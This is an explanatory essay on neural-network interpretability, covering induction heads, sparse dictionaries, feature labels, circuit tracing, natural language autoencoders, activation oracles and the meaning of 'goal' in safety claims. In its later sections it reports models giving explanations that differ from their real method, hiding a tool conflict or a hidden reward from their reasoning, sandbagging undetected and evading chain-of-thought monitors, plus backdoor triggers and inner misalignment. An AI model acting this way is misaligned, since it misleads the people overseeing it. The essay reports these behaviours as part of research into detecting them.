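Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use interpretable models in areas such as medicine and criminal justice instead of trying to explain opaque ones. One example is a short list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list is the procedure that produces the prediction, so anyone who reads it knows the model's workings, although the predictions may still be unfair or wrong.

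This objection applies to the tree that imitates a network. The tree can mislead people when it disagrees with the network, and if it always agreed, the hospital could use the tree instead.

The usual reply is that simple models are less accurate. Wu and colleagues did find that trees trained directly on the data were noticeably less accurate than their networks. Rudin disputes that this is generally true, because when data is limited, many different models usually do almost equally well, and some of them are probably simple. Ordinary methods for building trees may fail to find the good ones, and her group has developed algorithms that search for the best rule list.

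Her argument is most convincing for tables of records in which each column already means something to people, and weaker for pictures and language. The image networks she favours compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, which people can inspect, but their early layers remain opaque. It may also be too strict to require a model that people can understand just by looking at it, since even a 3D printer is hard to understand at a glance but much easier with an accurate manual.

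Both lines of work continue. Sharkey and colleagues (2025) describe interpretable design as an active area, with research on sparse decision trees and on networks that make predictions through named concepts. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, class integrated gradients and similar methods as "traditional" interpretability. These methods remain attractive because they take little compute, typically only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Methods that examine the internal parts take more compute and are harder to apply to large networks, but they can address questions that cannot be answered from inputs and outputs alone.

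### Two definitions of an induction head

Researchers can describe an internal part by its effects, so looking at the part doesn't guarantee an explanation by workings. For example, induction heads are attention heads that help a language model continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Ana Silva" and later "Ana", an induction head makes "Silva" more likely to come next.

In 2021 Elhage and others defined induction heads by how they do this. An attention head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position, then copies information from the positions where the two match. Treating each name as one token, the process has three steps:

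1. A head in an early layer copies information from each token to the next one, so the position of "Silva" now also holds the information that "Ana" came before it.
2. At the second "Ana", a head in a later layer forms a query that matches positions preceded by "Ana". The key at "Silva" contains what the early head put there, so it matches.
3. The later head copies "Silva" towards the output and raises its probability.

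Composition means using one head's output as part of another head's input. Here it happens through the keys, but it can also happen through the queries. With queries, an early head finds where "Ana" appeared before, and the later head uses that position to find the token after it. The definition by workings allows either route, so it doesn't identify a single mechanism.

In 2022, Olsson and others defined induction heads by their effects. They gave models a sequence of random tokens and then repeated it, so that knowledge of language wouldn't help predict the next token. They scored each attention head on how much it attended to the token that had followed the current token the first time, and on how much it raised that token's probability. They counted a head as an induction head if it scored high on both measures, however it produced those scores.

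They chose this definition because the weights of large models are much harder to analyse, and they tried to show that it coincides with the other definition in small models. This definition also let them follow many models through training. Heads with high scores appeared at around the time the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones.

However, the two definitions don't always pick out the same things. Even in very small language models, heads with high scores often do other things too. In a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions, one head acts as an induction head and also carries information forward from roughly the previous token. Someone who knew only its scores might expect disabling it to affect only the copying of repeated sequences. These examples don't show how often the definitions differ in large models.

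### Finding features

Since attention heads, like single units, often respond to several unrelated things, researchers use sparse autoencoders, also called sparse dictionaries, to find features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations x of part of a network as a combination of a few directions from a long list:

h = max(0, Ax + b)
x̂ = Dh + c

Each number in h is the strength of one feature, and each column of D is that feature's direction. The reconstruction x̂ should be close to x. Training adjusts A, b, D and c to minimise

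‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features or strong ones. Suppose two units have activations (3, 4), and the dictionary contains directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three times the first direction plus four times the second gives exactly (3, 4), with a penalty of 7λ. Five times the third direction also gives exactly (3, 4), but with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours a single feature with strength 5.

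If the dictionary were too small to include the third direction, the same activations would appear to contain two features. Real dictionaries have a similar problem, called feature splitting. Williams and colleagues note that the number of features researchers find depends on their settings, and that there is no principled way to choose between the results. They doubt that there is one correct choice, as they do for levels of description. Cirillo and colleagues add that, in practice, a dictionary may not contain the concept someone wants to study.

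A dictionary provides candidate parts of a mechanism but does not show how the network produces them. The formula for h extracts features from activations the network has already computed, and the network itself never performs this calculation.

### Labelling features by inputs or outputs

Researchers usually have another language model label the features, because there can be millions of them. The most common method collects the texts that activate a feature most strongly and asks the model what those texts have in common. It became widespread after Bills and others used GPT-4 to label the units of the much smaller GPT-2 in 2023. Huang and others then found that the labelled units lacked causal influence on the concepts in their labels.

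*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares this input-based method with two output-based ones. One finds the tokens that a feature promotes or suppresses by multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. The other sets the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 random texts, and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, a language model turns the list of tokens into a label.

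They studied about 12,000 features, some of them single units and the rest from sparse dictionaries, in four language models. Each label faced two tests:

- **Input test.** A language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average.
- **Output test.** The studied model continued openings such as "I think" while the researchers amplified the feature. They did the same with two random features. The label passed if another language model could use it to pick out the right set of texts, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

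Input-based labels did better on the input test and output-based labels on the output test, often by wide margins. Labels that combined all the evidence generally did best on both. But the output test remained difficult, with best scores of around 66% for features in the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its results) and between 45% and 50% for features inside the layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe the test as fairly noisy.

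A feature may need both kinds of label. One of their example features activates mainly on texts about competition in business and finance, but when the researchers amplify it, the model produces more words about war. Although either label alone would be misleading, together they suggest a feature for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the output-based label was more general. The other 13 pairs had no clear relation. A sample that included features whose labels had failed a test might contain more mismatches.

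Output-based labels can also reveal gaps in the texts that researchers use to find a feature's inputs. Some features appear "dead" because none of those texts activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based labels and tokens to write new inputs for 1,850 such features, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those inside the layers. Output-based methods also need at most a hundredth of the compute that input-based methods do. Their main weakness is that they depend on the model's vocabulary, so they may miss a feature that tracks, for example, a token's position.

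These results bear on an old question in the philosophy of mind about what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Williams and colleagues list several possible answers, including the state's relation to inputs, to behaviour, to training examples and to other internal states. The feature in the example represents business if inputs decide the matter and war if outputs do, and more measurements of either kind won't settle which view is right.

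Even a complete pair of labels specifies only what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output, not how the network computes it. The network might recognise a list of familiar phrases, or it might combine a feature for competition with one for hostility. Either mechanism could activate the feature on the same texts and have the same effect on the output.

### Tracing a circuit

To find out how a network computes a feature, researchers have to follow the connections between its parts. They often start with activation patching, such as the interchange interventions described earlier. Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate it on a network that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. They ran the network on the sounds of a vacuum cleaner and of rain, then ran it on the rain again, replacing one module's activations with those from the vacuum cleaner run. When they did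 this in the network's first block, the score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. Patching the same kind of module in the second or third block also changed the answer.

Cirillo and colleagues conclude that these early modules are causally responsible for the prediction. But the experiment doesn't show what the modules compute. They may detect something typical of vacuum cleaners, or they may pass on so much information about the sound that replacing it is almost the same as replacing the input. The example also involves only one pair of sounds.

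Patching every part separately takes a long time in a large network. Attribution patching is a faster approximation, which estimates the change in some measure of the output, M, as

ΔM ≈ (∂M/∂f) · (f(x̃) − f(x)).

Here f(x) and f(x̃) are a part's activations for the two inputs. If the activation rises from 2 to 5 and M initially changes by 4 per unit of activation, the estimate is 12. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every part, but an estimate can be wrong if M doesn't change at a steady rate.

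A circuit consists of the important parts and the connections between them. For induction heads, the connection provides most of the explanation. Suppose patching shows that an early head and a later head both matter for predicting "Silva". The two heads might contribute to the output separately, or the later one might depend on the early one. To find out, researchers can change only what the early head contributes to the later head's keys. If the later head then stops matching "Silva", this supports the three-step account.

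How much a circuit explains also depends on what researchers know about its parts. If they identified a head only by its scores on repeated sequences, the label "induction head" in a circuit diagram is what Craver calls a filler term.

| Method | What it describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Each input's average contribution to one output | How inputs combine, and all internal steps |
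| Counterfactual explanation | An input change that would alter the decision | Other such changes, and all internal steps |
| Local surrogate | Outputs for inputs close to one case | Distant inputs, and all internal steps |
| Decision tree fitted to outputs | Most of the network's predictions | Reasons for the cases where the two disagree, and all internal steps |
| Scores on repeated sequences | What an attention head does in one test | How it does this, and what else it does |
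| Sparse dictionary | Patterns that combine to give the activations | How the network computes and uses them |
| Input-based label | What activates a feature | Its effect on the output, and how the network computes it |
| Output-based label | What a feature makes more or less likely | What activates it, and how the network computes it |
| Activation patching | Which parts matter for the difference between two runs | What those parts compute |
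| Circuit | How parts combine to produce a behaviour | How each part works inside |

### Why each kind of study needs the other

Researchers who trace circuits also have to study behaviour. Williams and colleagues argue that the search for a mechanism normally begins with a careful description of what the mechanism is supposed to explain. Before looking for a copying circuit, for instance, researchers have to establish that the model copies, and in which kinds of text. A vague description can lead them to search for one circuit when several mechanisms produce the behaviour.

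Behaviour can also help researchers choose between possible mechanisms. Williams and colleagues recommend looking at unusual cases and patterns of failure, instead of only measuring how often a model succeeds. Suppose a text mentions "Ana Silva", then "Ana Costa", then "Ana" again. The three-step mechanism should make both surnames more likely, because both positions match the query. A mechanism that finds only the most recent "Ana" should favour "Costa". Comparing the two probabilities would give some evidence about which mechanism the model uses without examining its internals, although other parts of the model might also favour one of the names.

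Knowledge of the workings, in turn, suggests which behaviours to test. The head in the Python model carries information forward as well as copying repeated sequences, so a researcher who disables it should also test tasks that contain no repetition. Scores on repeated sequences would not suggest that test, but they are quick to compute for every head in a large model, while analysing a head's weights takes much longer. A sensible approach is to score all the heads, analyse those with high scores, and then check some with low scores, in case they use the same mechanism in a way the random sequences don't reveal.

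## Can a network's workings be put into human words?

Researchers at Anthropic asked the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. Its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the calculation inside the network and found a different method.

### Two accounts of 36 + 59

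The model's explanation was that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, kept the 5 and carried the 1, then added 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, which makes 95. The steps have to come in this order because the tens digit depends on the carry.

The features that Lindsey and colleagues found form two parallel paths. On one path the network adds roughly, and a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" activates another for "the sum is near 92". The other path uses only the last digits. A feature there works like an entry in a memorised addition table and turns "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "the sum ends in 5". Together the paths give 95, the only number ending in 5 that is within five of 92. Because numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, the network doesn't need to carry as long as its rough estimate is off by less than five.

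The two methods give the same answer to every sum when they work properly, so the model's account matches its behaviour but not its workings. The methods would produce different mistakes, though. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85, which is too low, while a network whose rough estimate is too far off could get either 85 or 105. With enough wrong answers, a researcher might be able to tell the methods apart without looking inside the network.

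Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating people's descriptions of carrying in its training text, but it learned to add as training adjusted its weights until the answers were right. Nothing in that process required its explanation to match its method. The researchers also traced how the model reached its answer in the conversation where it gave the explanation, and found the same features as when it was given the sum alone.

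The model had the words for a correct explanation. Phrases such as "near 92" and "ends in 5" are ordinary English, and an explanation using them would be simple enough for a child to follow. Instead, the model described how people add. One sum can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a right answer followed by a sensible explanation is poor evidence of how the model got the answer.

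The traced account also has weaknesses. Lindsey and colleagues traced the calculation in a replacement model, which imperfectly imitates the original using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They say the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from those successes.

Changing the original network provides better support. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. The same feature is active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. How the network detects that such different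 texts require addition is still unexplained.

### Do different learners form the same concepts?

English was enough to explain the sum because the network's features matched concepts that people already have. John Wentworth, who compared the two gearboxes, has proposed a reason to expect such matches more generally. Under his natural abstraction hypothesis, many kinds of learner, including people and neural networks, will converge on roughly the same concepts because some summaries of the world are much more useful than others.

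The argument starts from the fact that most details of a thing make no difference far away from it. A sealed can of gas contains an enormous number of molecules. Their individual positions don't help anyone predict what happens outside the can, but the temperature and pressure do. Let X be the full details of a thing, Y something distant from it, and S a short summary of X. If

P(Y | X) = P(Y | S),

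then a learner that wants to predict Y and has limited memory should learn S and ignore the rest of X.

A bent coin gives an exact example. A record of 1,000 flips takes 1,000 bits. If each flip has the same unknown chance of landing heads, regardless of earlier flips, then only the number of heads helps to predict later flips. That number has 1,001 possible values, so about 10 bits can store it. A gambler, a statistician and a neural network would all benefit from keeping this count, or an equivalent such as the proportion of heads.

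Trained networks provide some evidence for the hypothesis. Separately trained image networks regularly develop units that respond to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys do. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, cite studies that found correlates of human concepts, such as king safety, in chess programs. The finding that separately trained networks add modulo 59 in much the same way, if it holds up, also points towards convergence.

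Language models offer further, weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues compared the features that the same paragraphs activated in English, French and Chinese. They measured overlap as the number of features two texts share divided by the number that at least one activates. In the middle layers, translations overlapped much more than unrelated texts did, and the overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. The shared features therefore represent something less tied to a particular language. But the models learned from human writing, which already sorts the world into human concepts, so a match with those concepts is less surprising than it would be in a network trained on images or chess.

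One objection is that the best summary depends on what a learner is trying to predict. An engineer needs the pressure to predict whether the can will burst, while a firefighter needs to know which gas it holds to predict whether the gas will burn. Predicting text gives a language model a use for concepts that people have never needed. The feature for "6 plus 9, in sums, citations and tables of observations" is easy to describe, but no language has a word for it.

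Hewitt and colleagues object to the related idea that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as models grow. Changing one meaningless word in a prompt can still change a model's response drastically, and nobody knows how to reason about these changes. They also expect the gap to widen once machines do things that people can't. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, a top player. If a general concept lay behind that move, people haven't worked out what it was. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that such a concept may be natural and that people haven't found it yet.

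Even if the hypothesis is true, it covers only the concepts a learner ends up with, not how the learner computes with them. People and Claude 3.5 Haiku both represent the last digit of a sum, but they combine it with the other digits differently. Shared concepts would help researchers name what each part of a network produces, but they would still have to find out how the parts produce it.

### New words for machine concepts

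Hewitt and colleagues argue that existing human vocabulary is too small for understanding AI. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, even where one word seems to fit both. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Calling the unit's concept "sentiment" suggests that it covers everything people mean by that word. Hewitt and colleagues would write it as sentiment with a small M, for "machine", to remind readers that the two concepts probably differ in ways nobody has worked out.

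Opponents of Hewitt and colleagues can reply that a long enough description in existing words will convey any concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but point out that describing a house every time instead of saying "house" would be awkward. Without that word, there would also be no "houseboat" or "courthouse". The two sides therefore disagree more about how long an English description of a machine's concepts must be than about whether one is possible. The length depends on the concepts a person already has.

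A useful new word also needs the right level of detail. People don't have a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table because they would rarely use one. A word as general as "thing" conveys very little. Hewitt and colleagues consider a full mechanistic account of a network too detailed to be useful, and a record of its inputs and outputs not detailed enough. They add that a complete map of the connections in a worm's nervous system has not been enough for biologists to understand the worm.

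Their method for creating such words is called neologism embedding learning. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The researchers add a token for the new word and adjust only its embedding, using examples of preferred responses, until the model responds in the preferred way when the word is in the prompt. They made words for human ideas about the length and diversity of responses, and one, "good" with a small M, for the model's own standard of a good response. People can use these words in ordinary sentences, for instance to ask for a recipe that is "good" by the model's standard.

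By itself, such a word explains no more than "dormitive virtue" does, because it only names whatever the model treats as good. It becomes informative when people use it in many prompts and compare the results, much as a foreigner learns the meaning of "gezelligheid" by hearing when Dutch people say it. People learn the concept's effects this way, but not how the network computes it.

In a study that Hewitt and colleagues describe, Schut and others (2023) showed that people can learn some of a machine's concepts. They searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts that were new to human players but still teachable, and taught them to four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title. The grandmasters studied example positions and afterwards found AlphaZero's moves more often, without needing a definition in words. Schut and others chose champions because people learn best what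 is just beyond their current knowledge, and champions are closest to AlphaZero's level. Results from four exceptional players can't show how many such concepts are learnable, or whether anyone else could learn them.

### Models that answer questions about activations

Researchers can also train a language model to describe another model's activations in English, as Karvonen and others do in *Activation Oracles* (2025). An activation oracle is usually a copy of the model under study, trained further to accept activations as well as text. The researchers put the activations where words would normally go in the prompt and add a question, such as what language the text that produced them was in. They train the oracle on questions whose answers they already know.

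In two of the tests, the answer doesn't appear in the text. In one, the researchers trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the oracle had to name the word. In the other, the oracle had to discover that further training had made a model misaligned, meaning it pursued aims its developers didn't want. Oracles can do such tasks without having been trained on activations from the altered models.

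But a correct answer doesn't show that the oracle found it in the activations. Suppose the activations come from a passenger's letter of complaint about a late train, and a researcher asks whether the model represents the writer as angry. The oracle might recover the words of the letter and infer the anger from them. Its answer would be right, even though the model under study might never have made that inference. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this problem, as well as oracles' tendency to give vague or invented answers. It proposes two partial remedies: training on better conversations and giving the oracle activations from several layers and positions.

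An oracle can also fail to mention a concept that the model represents. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and finds that oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts after fine-tuning.

The question can affect an oracle's answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording could shift scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, it made up a story about a memorable brand name.

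### From activations to sentences and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore developed a method that requires no questions, the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from this text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate estimates.

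The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 10 and the reconstructions give 3, the fraction of error removed is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries in which another Claude model guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. A penalty then discouraged the verbaliser from drifting too far from that style. The researchers also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the ordinary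 meaning seems to carry most of the information.

The descriptions can suggest how a model reached an answer. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used it instead of the tool's result. The researchers then found that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the problem, and that these features influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

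In another case, early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned that the user was really Russian, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers.

In both cases the sentences supplied a hypothesis, and the evidence for it came from elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also recommend using the method this way, because many of the sentences are false. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about the theme of a text were plausible 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about names and 24% for claims about details. For example, a description may correctly identify a passage as being about Korean historical records but name a source the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more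 trust in claims about themes and in claims that recur at several positions in the text.

The researchers also tested the descriptions by intervention. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description at the end of that first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match, then turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the next line with "mouse" or "house".

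This is good evidence that the activation influences the rhyme, but weaker evidence that the description is right about what the activation does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that, in a similar experiment, the difference between the two versions carries the content of the edit into the model. The model may respond to that difference much as it would to a prompt containing the same words.

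### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is to the reconstruction score. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing what it does, just as a postal address identifies a house without including the number of rooms.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* reports an experiment that supports this objection. The researchers trained one autoencoder on normal summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. They then gave both the same reconstruction training.

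| | Started on normal summaries | Started on false summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained before that training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained afterwards | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims afterwards | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder recovered activations almost as well as the first, although more than 99% of its claims were implausible. Training for reconstruction also made the first autoencoder's claims less plausible.

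A likely reason is that most of the useful information is in a small part of each description. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph, which describes that word, reached 0.67. The false claims may also vary with the text in ways that the reconstructor can learn to use.

The experiment used a fairly small and old model, Qwen2.5-7B, and only 20,000 documents. Its results on truth may not hold for larger models, since the Opus 4.6 autoencoder produced far more plausible claims. But that autoencoder's reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61, so a high score doesn't guarantee true sentences. Training also removed some kinds of error. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 steps, presumably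 because it took up space and carried no information about the activation.

Two later papers test the claims more directly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately on whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it, and includes an audit of 1,517 claims. It explicitly does not assess whether a claim describes what the model goes on to compute. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) test whether the descriptions reveal that a hint misled a model or that a model made something up without saying so. They improved the results by using several layers and positions, and they also reduced the number of false claims, but training for too long made some results worse.

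Even a true sentence from these methods usually describes only what information an activation contains, not whether or how the network uses it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their method cannot currently reveal the algorithms a model implements. Its sentences can still save a great deal of time, because researchers need to know what to look for before they trace a circuit.

### The activity that a model can put into words

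Some information in a network may never be put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model trained to behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. The model may be unable to state the trigger even though mechanistic methods can detect it.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for the representations that a model can put into words. Their "Jacobian lens" finds the concepts that an activation is "poised to verbalize" by measuring the activation's average causal effect on the model's eventual outputs across many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. If a small increase in an activation raises the score of the word "spider" by 3 in one context and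 by 1 in another, the average effect is 2.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the representations they found to a global workspace. In global workspace theory, a small part of the brain's activity is available for report, deliberate reasoning and flexible use, while the rest is automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts a person's plan for where to go shopping, which she can describe, with the automatic adjustments that keep her upright. Anthropic invited outside comments, including from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory. The comparison is about what the representations are available for, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* notes that the result doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

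Like output-based feature labels, the lens describes an activation only by its effects. Averaging can also hide an effect that depends on context. For example, an activation that raises a word's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half has an average effect of zero.

If most of a network's activity lies outside this workspace, even a model's accurate statements about itself can cover only a small part of its workings. That might also help explain the "carried the 1" answer, if the model can't report its features for rough size and last digit.

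### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is a more plausible description of the workings than an explanation written afterwards, because it can be part of them. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a model that writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" can use the written carry when it adds the tens.

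Researchers can test whether the model uses a written step by changing that step, say from 15 to 16, and letting the model continue. If the answer becomes 96, the written step mattered. If the answer is still 95, the model probably reached it some other way or corrected the error.

A chain of thought can also omit something that affected the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. The result was sensitive to small details of the set-up.

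They found a similar gap among 16 standard evaluations. In ten of them, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested in more than 5% of cases that the model took the task for a test. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote anything suggesting this. Šekrst and Geld caution that the activations may reflect only how artificial the prompts look, not a belief that someone is testing the model.

Developers rely on chains of thought to notice misbehaviour, and they call a model's reasoning "monitorable" if a reader or another model can detect misbehaviour from it. Reasoning can be monitorable without fully explaining the model's behaviour. If a model writes "I'll skip the safety check", a monitor can flag it even if the sentence explains nothing about how the network chose to skip the check.

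When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better able to control what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. The model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

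These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor, and that the company found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. The company thinks the risk of evasion may therefore be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A model can do such tasks without writing much down, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59.

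How much a model can calculate without writing anything down depends partly on its design. Astra uses a looped transformer, according to Fortune (2026). In this type of network, activations can pass through the same layers several times before the next token appears, so the model can do more calculation between written words. The safety experts Fortune spoke to feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. They were not necessarily worried that it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

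## Which kind of explanation can a claim about an AI system's safety rest on?

A developer who can't follow all of a model's reasoning may still have to decide whether the model is safe to release. The decision often depends on a claim about the model's goals, such as the claim that it won't try to stop people from shutting it down. "The system pursues X" can be an explanation by effects, which summarises what the system does, or an explanation by workings, which says that something inside the system represents X and steers the system towards it.

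### Two meanings of "goal"

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a behavioural definition by MacDermott and others. Under this definition, a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that people can predict its decisions by assuming it is pursuing the goal as well as possible. For example, if a mouse in a maze turns towards the cheese at every junction, people can use this assumption to predict every turn. If the mouse turns at random, their predictions will be no better than tossing a coin.

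We can measure the difference in bits. Suppose every junction offers two ways, and the mouse takes the one towards the cheese 90% of the time. Someone who expects this needs an average of

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

to record each turn, while a random turn takes 1 bit. Assuming that the mouse wants the cheese therefore saves 0.53 bits per junction. It would save a full bit for a mouse that always turned towards the cheese, and nothing for one that wandered.

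A mechanistic definition requires the system to contain a representation of the goal and a process that picks actions by how well they serve it. A program that searches a map of the maze for a route to the cheese has both, while one that always turns towards the stronger smell has neither, although it might reach the cheese just as often. A program with a clear goal and an ineffective search method would satisfy the mechanistic definition but score badly on the behavioural one.

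Inner misalignment is a failure in which developers train a system for one goal and get a system with another. Researchers define it either by behaviour or by mechanism. Suppose a program learns in mazes where the cheese is always in the top right corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" predict the same moves until someone moves the cheese. If the program then heads efficiently for the empty corner, it is misaligned by the behavioural definition, whatever its internal workings. The mechanistic definition applies only if the program itself runs a search guided by an objective that differs from the one its developers rewarded.

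As with induction heads, the behavioural definition is easier to check, because researchers can't yet reliably find an objective inside a trained network.

### Problems with both definitions

Rajcic and Søgaard think that both kinds of definition have problems. In a maze without cheese, no turn is better than any other, so a mouse that wanders at random counts as pursuing the cheese as well as it can, and so does a stone. MacDermott and others avoid this result by ruling out goals that a system can't affect. But suppose a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Whether the mouse affects this outcome depends on how someone models its choices. Everitt and others have proposed measuring what a system can do, then comparing its behaviour with the best it could manage.

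It is harder to determine how specific the goal is. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and each experiment that separates two of these leaves finer distinctions unresolved. The mathematics also becomes difficult with several agents. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

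Mechanistic definitions avoid some of these problems but have others. Different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms, so a probe that detects the goal in one system may miss it in another. A goal can also depend partly on the outside world. A mouse looking only for something yellow may find cheese every time, even if nothing in its brain represents cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a study by El-Gaby and others in which cells in mouse brains tracked the animals' progress through a task. The mice could reach the goal without representing it explicitly.

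Rajcic and Søgaard tested the mechanistic approach by training up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating groups of points. They then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights, but it did no better than chance. This is limited evidence against the approach, because separating points is hardly a goal in the sense that matters for safety, and the classifier received raw weights, whereas researchers more often look for representations in activations.

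The two authors conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement only shows how well a particular model of an agent fits a system. They accept that such measurements can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions. Some vagueness is tolerable for many safety claims. For example, a shopkeeper can predict that a mouse will get into the larder without knowing whether it wants cheese or specifically mozzarella.

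### The argument from untested conditions

Rajcic and Søgaard recommend putting AI agents in realistic simulations and watching what they do. A common argument holds that no evidence of this kind can be enough:

1. A claim that a system is safe covers all the conditions in which people will use it, including some that nobody has tested.
2. Tests of behaviour show only what the system did in the tested conditions.
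3. Two systems can behave identically in those conditions and differently in others.
4. Test results alone therefore can't support a claim about untested conditions.
5. Such a claim has to rest on knowledge of the workings.

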